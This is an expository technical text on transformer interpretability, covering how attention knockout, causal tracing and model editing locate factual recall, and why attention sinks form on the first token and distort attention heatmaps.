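Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion. They took prompts from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, and kept only those that the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

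### Blocking a route between two positions

Attention knockout changes the scores before the softmax. Let $N$ be the last position, $B$ the set of positions to block, and $s^{(\ell,h)}_{Nj}$ the score that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives position $j$. The knockout sets

$$s^{(\ell,h)}_{Nj} = -\infty \quad \text{for every } j \in B, \text{ every head } h \text{ and every layer } \ell \text{ in the window}$$

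As in the soup example, the blocked weights become zero and the row's other weights rise. No weights are blocked in the other rows, so earlier positions can still attend to the subject and to one another.

Geva and colleagues blocked either the subject positions, the other positions before the last, or the last position's attention to itself. The window covered nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and they moved it through the network from bottom to top. For each window they recorded

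$$\text{relative change} = \frac{P_{\text{knockout}} - P}{P}$$

where $P$ is the normal probability of the model's answer. A fall from 0.40 to 0.16 is a change of −60%.

Equal percentage drops in an answer's probability can reflect very different changes inside the model. A fall from 0.10 to 0.04 is a 60% drop and lowers the answer's log-odds (its logit relative to all the alternatives combined) by about 1. A fall from 0.98 to 0.39 is also a 60% drop, but it lowers the log-odds by 4.3.

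### First the relation, then the subject

Blocking the non-subject positions, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in the earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60%. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject later.

This order doesn't simply follow the word order of the prompt. When the relation came before the subject, subject information still arrived in the same range of layers.

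Most of the subject information used in the prediction comes from the subject's last token, the only subject position that can attend to the whole name. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived when the prompt's last position could attend to that token but to no other part of the subject. When the only subject token it could attend to was a different one, the probability of the predicted answer typically fell by 50% to 100%.

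To see what the vector at that token contains, Geva and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. They multiplied the vector by the model's output matrix, as if the vector were the final residual stream, and listed the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list includes "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with 4.1% of those listed for the average of the subject's input vectors.

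The feed-forward layers add most of this information. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

### How attention reads out the answer

The subject's vector carries information about many related words, but the model has to answer with one. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to what each attention layer adds at the last position. They counted an extraction whenever a layer's top token was the model's final answer. The table shows the share of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

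| What the last position can attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything except the non-subject positions | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Feed-forward layers also produced the answer as their top token, but for fewer prompts: 31.3% in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J.

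The attention layers do more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. In GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector before an attention layer moved it to first place. Some of the knowledge may be in the heads themselves. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's value and output matrices linked a subject token to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

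A heatmap of such a head would show only that the last position attends to "iPod", not the step from there to "Apple".

The evidence for extraction is less direct than the knockout results. The logit lens only approximates what a vector contains, especially in early layers, and finding the answer in a layer's output doesn't prove that the model needs it there. But the extractions occur in the same layers where blocking the subject harms the prediction most, which makes the account more convincing.

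### What knockout adds, and what it can miss

Ablating a head removes everything it moves, while a knockout blocks only one route through it. The knockout blocks that route in every head in the window, which in GPT-2 XL, with 25 heads per layer, means 225 heads at once. A backup head within the window therefore can't restore the route, whereas backup heads in GPT-2 small hid most of the effect of ablating the name movers. However, a knockout doesn't identify which heads were responsible or what information they carried.

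The procedure also ignores how large the blocked weights were. A big drop in probability shows that the model relies on the blocked connections, which supports a claim about mechanism, but it doesn't show that a heatmap correctly ranks the words by importance.

Rescaling the remaining weights makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose one head has these invented attention weights at the last position, with "is owned" treated as a single item.

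| | Beats | Music | is owned | by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weights | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After blocking the whole subject | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| After blocking only "Music" | 0.67 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Blocking the whole subject more than triples the weight on the relation, so the answer may get worse because of this extra weight as well as the missing subject. The problem is worst when the first position is blocked, since it is the usual attention sink.

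Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment without blocking the first position. The largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained, so the evidence is stronger for the order of events than for the size of the effects. The 40% could also be too low, because when the subject starts the prompt, its first token is left unblocked, and that token may be the whole subject.

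Information can also reach the last position indirectly. The position of "is" can collect information from "Music", and the last position can then collect it from "is" without attending to the subject. Blocking attention across a range of layers makes it harder for information to get through in a neighbouring layer, but it doesn't prevent this indirect route.

Wider windows locate the effect less precisely. If blocking a nine-layer window centred on layer 30 lowers the probability, the critical layer could be anywhere from 26 to 34, or several of those layers could contribute. But narrow windows can miss the effect altogether. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation in one layer at a time made no noticeable difference.

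### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had used causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then restored one activation at a time to its value from the normal run and measured how many percentage points the answer's probability recovered.

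The noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored feed-forward and attention layers separately at that token, the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

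Causal tracing finds places where restoring information is enough to partly recover the answer, while knockout finds routes that the model can't easily replace. Results from both methods fit an account in which feed-forward layers build up information at the subject's last token and later attention carries it to the end. Meng and colleagues think the facts are stored in middle feed-forward layers, whereas Geva and colleagues also point to earlier feed-forward layers and to the attention heads.

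The roles of attention and feed-forward layers in recalling facts may vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that feed-forward layers had the larger effect in GPT and Llama models, as in earlier work. In small Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers at the subject's last token had a larger effect than restoring feed-forward layers. But if those attention layers were essential, keeping them corrupted should have clearly weakened the recovery, and it barely did.

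Choe and colleagues think the second test gave a conflicting result because it didn't suppress attention enough. They then zeroed the layers' outputs and counted how many of the top predictions fitted the subject, and the results again favoured attention. Because they changed both the intervention and the measure, it's hard to tell which change resolved the conflict.

### Finding a fact and editing it

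If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. Meng and colleagues tested their account with an editing method called ROME. It treats a feed-forward layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when given a key. ROME finds a key $k_*$ that represents the subject, such as the Space Needle, and a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that

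$$\hat W k_* = v_*$$

while disturbing the other stored associations as little as possible. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm the location.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results predict editing success for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. For edits at layer 6, the default choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

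Taken alone, these figures make the case against tracing look stronger than it is. ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. An edit to the subject's vector in the last layer probably fails because no later attention layer can carry it to the end of the prompt.

Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editing task used a noisy subject, as causal tracing does.

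Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things. Tracing estimates where a normal run carries information about the fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model normally stores the fact there, and a mismatch between the two results doesn't prove that the tracing was wrong.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. They tested which layers have to process the subject in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the subject's vectors through a few chosen layers and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process the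 subject.

Most facts needed more than one layer, often nonadjacent ones, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also worked. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds if it changes any step needed to produce the answer, even if the fact isn't stored there. But the alternative sets show what the model can do with patched activations, and it may never use them in a normal run.

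### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A model can answer correctly without remembering the fact. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They judged that 510 probably allow such a shortcut and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

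They built new sets of prompts to separate these cases and repeated the knockout on GPT-2 XL with the same nine-layer window.

| Case | How they selected the prompts | Largest drop after blocking the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known facts, with correct answers that stay consistent across rewordings and no detected shortcut | 80% |
| Guesswork | Answers of the right type, such as a city, that change with the wording | 40% |
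| Heuristic | Consistent answers about invented people, with one detected shortcut | None |
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | 7% |

The late flow of subject information is thus strongest where the model seems to recall a fact. The earlier figure of 60% lies between the results for recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues suspect that it averages over both. The relation also mattered less for exact recall than the original experiment suggested. Blocking the non-subject positions lowered the probability by about 50% for guesses and generic text, and by less for exact recall.

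Causal tracing has the same problem. Only prompts answered by exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. When Saynova and colleagues mixed prompts answered by recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the average still showed the peak, although two thirds of the prompts came from groups without a clear one.

The result for heuristics is odd, because a model that infers nationality from a name has to use the name. But the group also includes answers suggested by the wording alone, such as "London" after "was born in", which don't depend on the subject. Information about the name could also reach the last token through other positions. The sorting isn't perfect either, since Saynova and colleagues found that results within each group depend on how probable the predictions are.

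### Other languages

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, ran knockouts on three multilingual models. Subject information again reached the last position mainly in later layers, and the pattern was similar across languages. But relation information didn't always come first. In XGLM, it mattered most in the early layers and stayed important to the end, while in EuroLLM and mT5 its importance peaked once early and again late. In XGLM and EuroLLM, feed-forward layers also contributed much to producing the answer.

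Fierro and colleagues then copied the last position's vector from an English prompt into the model's run on a prompt in another language. The copied vector carried over both the relation and the output language, and the model applied them to the subject of the new prompt. This suggests that the model represents subjects in largely the same way across languages. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last position encoded the relation first and the language later.

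Llama-3.2-3B tends to produce an English answer in its middle layers and translate it near the end, and recall can fail at either stage, according to *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025). The paper used the logit lens and found that at layer 16, the relation was the top token at the last position for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.65% of prompts in other languages. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the model had the right English word internally but failed to translate it.

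The logit lens doesn't show that these steps cause the answer, so Lu and colleagues also intervened. At layer 21, they added a vector representing the average difference between translation prompts and factual prompts. The model then turned a correct English answer into a correct final answer 67.74% of the time, up from 39.56%. This is good evidence that many of the errors occur because the model doesn't fully use its ability to translate.

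Frontier models also fail to retrieve some facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but can't directly recall 26% to 34%.

### A model without softmax attention

Mamba models carry information forward in a running state that they update at each token, instead of ordinary attention. The calculation can still be written as a table of how much each position draws on each earlier one. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set chosen entries of this table to zero and compared the results with those for GPT-2, using 672 facts that all the models recalled correctly.

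Blocking the subject in the later middle layers lowered the answer's probability in every model. The entries in Mamba's table don't have to add up to 1, so removing one doesn't automatically redistribute its weight to the others. The late flow of subject information is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect of the softmax.

The models were less consistent in the rest of the sequence. GPT-2 depended on the relation in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it only in later layers. In Mamba-1, blocking the last position's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues do not explain this result, which shows that a knockout can change a prediction in ways that have little to do with missing information.

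### Reading a table in the prompt

When a prompt contains a table, the model can look up the answer there instead of recalling it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, blocked attention to all the table's tokens in one quarter of the layers at a time. They tested five models on questions such as which nation won the most gold medals.

The score of TAMA, a Llama-based model fine-tuned for tables, fell by 58.8 points when Wang and colleagues blocked attention in the first quarter of its layers and by 56.3 when they blocked it in the second. Blocking the last quarter lowered its score by only 6.5 points. The other two Llama-based models followed a similar pattern, but both Qwen-based models did much worse whichever quarter was blocked. A rule about which layers use the prompt may therefore not carry over from one model family to another.

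The early losses are compatible with the late flow of subject information in GPT-2 XL. Geva and colleagues blocked attention only from the last position. The table mask, as described, blocks attention to the table from any position, so it may also keep information in the row and column headings from reaching the cells. Early masking could then damage the model's representation of the table before the model starts retrieving the answer.

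Wang and colleagues also describe the mask as setting weights to zero. If they did this after the softmax and didn't rescale the other weights, each head's output would lose the table's share, and the other weights wouldn't grow to make up for it as they do in the original knockout.

They also measured the length of the weighted value vectors that the table adds to the residual stream. This contribution grows through the network and peaks near the final layers. Yet in the Llama models, those are the layers where blocking the table does the least damage. Wang and colleagues think late layers amplify an answer the model has already computed. If so, attention to the table can add a lot to the residual stream in layers where the model can do almost as well without it.

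## Heavy attention on the first token

Geva and colleagues found smaller effects when they left the first position out of their knockouts. One likely reason is the attention sink. Many heads in decoder-only models give the first position most of their attention, whatever token is there. That token is often a start marker that the software puts before every text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that sinks make models harder to interpret because much of the attention goes to tokens that carry little information.

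### How much attention the first token gets

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start marker on a typical prompt. They also found that heads giving the marker more than 80% of their attention on average made up 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

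Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, used a lower threshold, counting every head that gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. The table shows the percentage of such heads for three kinds of text.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
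| Llama-2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

The sink remains when the text is meaningless, so it can't depend much on what the text is about. It disappears in Mistral and Llama when every token is the same, because these models then compute the same vector at every position and the first one no longer stands out. GPT-2 XL keeps its sink, probably because it adds a different position vector to each token.

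The share of heads counted as "sink heads" was 99% in Llama-3-8B but 46% in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The difference is probably due mostly to the threshold used to count them, though the prompts also differed. A percentage of sink heads is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

### Somewhere to put the weight

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. Lowering all the scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But a head can make its output small by giving most of its weight to a position with a tiny value vector.

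Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that seems to work this way. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start marker. In the text they examined, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest.

In the following example with invented numbers, a head has nothing to add at the word "slept". The start marker's score is about 3.4 higher than the other tokens' scores, which are all equal.

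| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.91 | (0.02, 0) | (0.018, 0) | 0.018 |
| old | 0.03 | (2, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.060 |
| dog | 0.03 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.09) | 0.090 |
| slept | 0.03 | (1, 1) | (0.03, 0.03) | 0.042 |

The marker has 91% of the weight but contributes less than any other token. The head's summed values are (0.108, 0.12), a vector of length 0.16. If the head spread its weight evenly over the three words, the length would be 1.67.

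In real models, the sink's value vector is small but not zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the length of the first token's value vector relative to a typical one in the same head, in five Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. At 0.30, a sink with a weight of 0.8 would add a vector 0.24 times the typical length. The other tokens share the remaining 0.2 of the weight, so if their value vectors are of typical length, together they add at most 0.2 times that length. A large weight on the first token therefore doesn't prove that the head is doing nothing.

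The first token attends only to itself, so its value vector in a given head carries no information about the text that follows. If every text begins with the same marker, that vector is the same every time, and only the attention weight on it varies.

### Weighted values in BERT

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had already shown how much this matters for reading heatmaps. Instead of the attention weight $a_{ij}$ alone, they measured the length of the vector that the head actually adds to its output from each position:

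$$\|a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, and $b_V$ is a constant that BERT adds to every value vector.

In a test on 992 Wikipedia passages, each passage started with an opening marker and contained two separator tokens. BERT gave large attention weights to these special tokens and to commas and full stops, but all of them contributed little when measured by the length of the weighted vectors.

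The attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ tend to offset each other. For the separator, their rank correlation was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to get the shortest vectors from it. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

The short vectors changed how researchers could read BERT's heatmaps, because they explain how the separator can receive so much attention yet have so little effect, which nobody had shown before. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues had found that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. They had suggested that when no other token is relevant, a head attends to the separator as a kind of "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Brunner and colleagues' effective attention also removes much of the weight on the separator, which is consistent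 with this explanation.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary words. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of $f(x)$. The correlation with attention weight was 0.06. So BERT reduces the influence of common words such as "the" mostly through their value vectors, which an attention heatmap doesn't show.

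The length of a weighted vector is a better guide to a token's contribution than the token's attention weight, but it still doesn't measure importance. Two long vectors can cancel out, and a short one can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. The length, like the weight, also covers only one layer.

### Taking the sink away

Removing the first token can make a model break down, even though that token contributes so little. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, where they wanted chatbots to handle very long conversations without running out of memory. The obvious method is to store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but the models failed as soon as the first tokens were gone.

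The damage showed up in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it could use only the last 1,024 tokens. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40.

To test whether the content of those four tokens mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks. Perplexity rose only to 5.60. Replacing the tokens raised average loss by about 0.04 nats per token, while removing them raised it by about 6.9. The model's performance therefore depended on having tokens in those positions, but hardly at all on which tokens they were.

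The reason is the same rescaling that complicates attention knockout. In the example above, removing the sink would raise the weight on each of the three words from 0.03 to 0.33, and a head that normally adds almost nothing would add a lot of irrelevant information. When this happens in hundreds of heads at once, later layers get inputs unlike any they received in training.

Performance drops much more in some models than in others. The next table gives perplexities for a longer test, with the total number of stored tokens held constant for each model.

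| Model | No initial tokens | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

### Changing what the sink holds

Removing the sink changes where attention goes. A more precise test changes only the value vector at the sink and leaves the attention weights alone. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on small artificial models and on vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words.

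In one artificial task, a single head had to add nothing at some positions and make a large change at others. It learned to give an extra token 99.3% of its attention where it had to add nothing and 1.2% where it had to make a large change. After multiplication by the output matrix, that token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. The table compares the effects of three interventions on this head's error with their effects in the "slept" example, where the ordinary value vector comes from "old".

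| Intervention | Length of summed values in the example | Error of the trained head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | 0.15 | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary value vector | 1.91 | 0.500 |
| Block attention to the sink | 1.67 | 0.144 |

Setting the first token's value vector to zero changes almost nothing because the vector was nearly zero already. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector does the most damage, which shows that the large attention weight has a real effect. The weight multiplies whatever vector is at that position, and the head's output stays small only because that vector is small.

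Sinks in trained vision transformers fell into two groups. Those with very short value vectors behaved like the one in the artificial task. Others had value vectors of ordinary length, and setting those vectors to zero clearly changed the model's internal vectors. Fesser and colleagues call this second group broadcast sinks because they add much the same vector at every position. Both kinds appear as a bright column in a heatmap, so the heatmap alone can't show whether a head is idle or adding a vector at every position.

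Even the broadcast sinks seem to carry little information about the particular image. Replacing the sink's value vector with the sink's value vector from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value vector.

These value-swapping tests don't cover language models. The closest evidence for those comes from *BOS Summary* (2026), which let the start marker attend to the whole prompt while the model was reading it, with no retraining or other changes. This improved reasoning about text and images in several models. An earlier method, OutRo, had gained only marginally from the same change on questions about video and sound, so the benefit may depend on the task. Still, the result suggests that heads can pick up useful information from the sink if the model can put some there.

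In an ordinary language model, heavy attention to the first token is weak evidence that the token's content influenced the prediction. The attention is still part of how the model works, because it keeps heads from adding unneeded information.

Any first token can usually attract this heavy attention, but there are two exceptions. First, some models depend on a particular marker. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the same marker at the start of every training sequence, and removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The share of sink heads fell from 91% to almost zero because the next token didn't attract the same attention. Second, in a prompt without a marker, the first token may be part of the subject, as in "Beats Music is owned by". Attention to "Beats" could reflect its position, its meaning or both, and a heatmap can't show which.

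### Why training produces sinks

Gu and colleagues trace sinks to the requirement that the weights add up to 1. They tested this by training small language models (about 60 million parameters) that differed only in how attention worked. Some had an extra learned key in each head, with a fixed value vector and no token attached to it. Others replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each weight separately, so all the weights can be close to zero.

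| Attention design | Sink heads at first token | Sink heads at extra key | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Extra key with a zero value vector | 0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Extra key with a long value vector | 25.9% | 1.5% | 3.71 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to add up to 1 | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |

This is strong evidence because the sink moves as the account predicts. The extra key becomes the sink when it contributes nothing, and stops being the sink when its value vector is long. Sinks nearly vanish when the weights no longer have to add up to 1, and return when that requirement is restored. A sigmoid model with a billion parameters also had few sinks, though its loss was slightly higher than the softmax version's (3.10 versus 3.07).

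Barbero and colleagues try to explain why so many heads add nothing. In a deep model with a long text, repeatedly mixing information can make the vectors at different positions too similar to be useful. They argue that sinks slow this down by keeping many heads inactive.

They give three kinds of evidence. First, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the model's internal vectors when the start marker was missing. Second, small models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences had many, even though all the models saw the same total amount of text. Third, the larger Llama 3.1 models had more sink heads.

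The training experiment is the most convincing of these. Gemma normally gets a start marker, so removing it may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the sink's normal purpose. The Llama comparison covers only three models, which differ in depth and number of heads as well as size. Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families, Pythia. However, their threshold is lower, which leaves less room for differences between models in which nearly every head already passes it.

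The two accounts are compatible because Gu and colleagues explain why a head that should add nothing needs a sink, while Barbero and colleagues explain why it might be better for the head to add nothing. The sigmoid models are evidence against the stronger claim that sinks are necessary, but not against the need to limit mixing, because a sigmoid head can reduce its output without a sink.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also conclude that models can do without sinks, because the researchers could suppress sinks without making language modelling worse. They agree that the length of the training texts matters, but they think sinks help certain heads concentrate their attention on nearby words. The effect of training length fits both explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them.

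One possible reason the sink forms at the first position is that every later position can attend to it, as Xiao and colleagues point out. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the effect of another property, that the first position can attend only to itself. In texts without a start marker, they forced the 16th position to attend only to itself as well. The share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0 to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Mistral relies more on the start marker, and removing it cut the share of heads with a sink at the first position from 98% to 3%.

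The attention sink in GPT-2 small comes from position information. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that in the later layers, the first position gets 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of each text. Erasing the first token's own vector but keeping its position vector left this at 56.1%. Replacing its position vector with the second token's reduced it to 1.7%. Other models have sinks without the parts that produce the one in GPT-2, so no single circuit produces them all.

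Some newer models, including Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss, have designs meant to reduce sinks. One method is to add a gate that can shrink a head's output directly. Fesser and colleagues found that such gates removed the no-op sinks from a vision transformer but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Gates also make heatmaps harder to interpret, because a head can attend strongly to a meaningful word while its gate keeps nearly all of the word's information out of the residual stream.

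## Shifting attention in pretrained language models

Removing an attention sink or blocking a route reduces attention to chosen positions. Researchers can also increase attention and see whether the model does better. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens. They suspected that these frequent tokens collect information from nearby words and relay it to later ones. If so, attending to them more should help a model use earlier text.

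They had some evidence for this in OPT-1.3B, a Meta model with 24 layers. When line breaks replaced the prepositions among the 60 tokens before a word, that word's probability fell by 0.095, compared with 0.068 when they replaced the same number of content words. GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B showed no consistent dependence on prepositions.

### Adding a bias to the scores

The intervention adds a constant to the attention score of every function token before the softmax:

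$$a'_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(s_{ij} + B_j\right), \qquad B_j = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is a function token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dangal and Shakya applied the same bias in every head of every layer, with δ set to 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2. Adding δ to a score multiplies the token's weight by $e^\delta$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. When δ is 2, the factor is 7.39. The table uses invented weights to show the effect on one head.

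| Tokens | Normal weight | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Function tokens | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Content words | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The bias also takes weight from other tokens, and its effect can depend on which of them lose the most. If the weight comes from an attention sink, the head adds information it would otherwise have left out, but if it comes from content words, the head loses information. In an audio language model, *Inherited Heads* (2026) found that the source of the added attention depended on the strength of the bias.

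To check that the bias worked, Dangal and Shakya measured average attention to function tokens five positions back. With a δ of 2, this average rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B, increases of 16% and 24%.

These increases are surprisingly small. In a single head, a factor of 7.39 would raise attention to function tokens by only 16% if they already had about 84% of it. The averages may instead include other kinds of token, since OPT's starting value of 0.0113 equals its average attention to all tokens five positions back. Such an average would mix large gains at function tokens with losses elsewhere, so the bias would have moved more attention than the check suggests.

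### Small and inconsistent effects

The table shows the results in percentage points, where a positive number is an improvement. Each seed is a separate run with a different random sample.

| Model | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | No significant improvement; the largest was +0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40 tokens, about zero overall |
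| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse at every δ; the largest change was −5.03 at 10 tokens |

In OPT, the bias helped by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and hurt by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. The harm at 40 tokens had a p-value of 0.019, which would not be significant after the correction for multiple tests that Dangal and Shakya applied to GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

The harm in Llama-3.2-3B is also doubtful, because the result rests on two seeds and the largest drop came from the weakest bias. A δ of 0.1 multiplies a weight by only 1.11 before rescaling, so it is odd that this did more damage than a δ of 2.

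A more basic problem is that Dangal and Shakya don't define the outcome behind these percentage points. They call it degradation, but the only percentage they define under that name is the fall in average attention with distance:

$$\text{degradation}(d) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{average attention } d \text{ tokens back}}{\text{average attention 5 tokens back}}\right) \times 100\%$$

In GPT-2, this measure is 52% at 10 tokens and 92% at 80 tokens. If the bias experiment used the same measure, its results show how the bias changed the attention curve, not whether it changed the model's predictions. The discussion treats the results as changes in behaviour, so the measure may have been different. But a null result is hard to interpret without knowing what stayed the same.

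### Is average attention only descriptive?

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is largely descriptive, meaning it summarises what a model does but doesn't control how well the model uses earlier text. They also cite a retrieval test in which each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%.

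Average attention falls faster with distance in Llama (90% by 80 tokens) than in OPT (82%), so the attention curves correctly predict that Llama will do worse, although the paper says they predict the opposite. The results within each model fit the paper's conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, even though average attention fell. However, increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made the names easier to tell apart.

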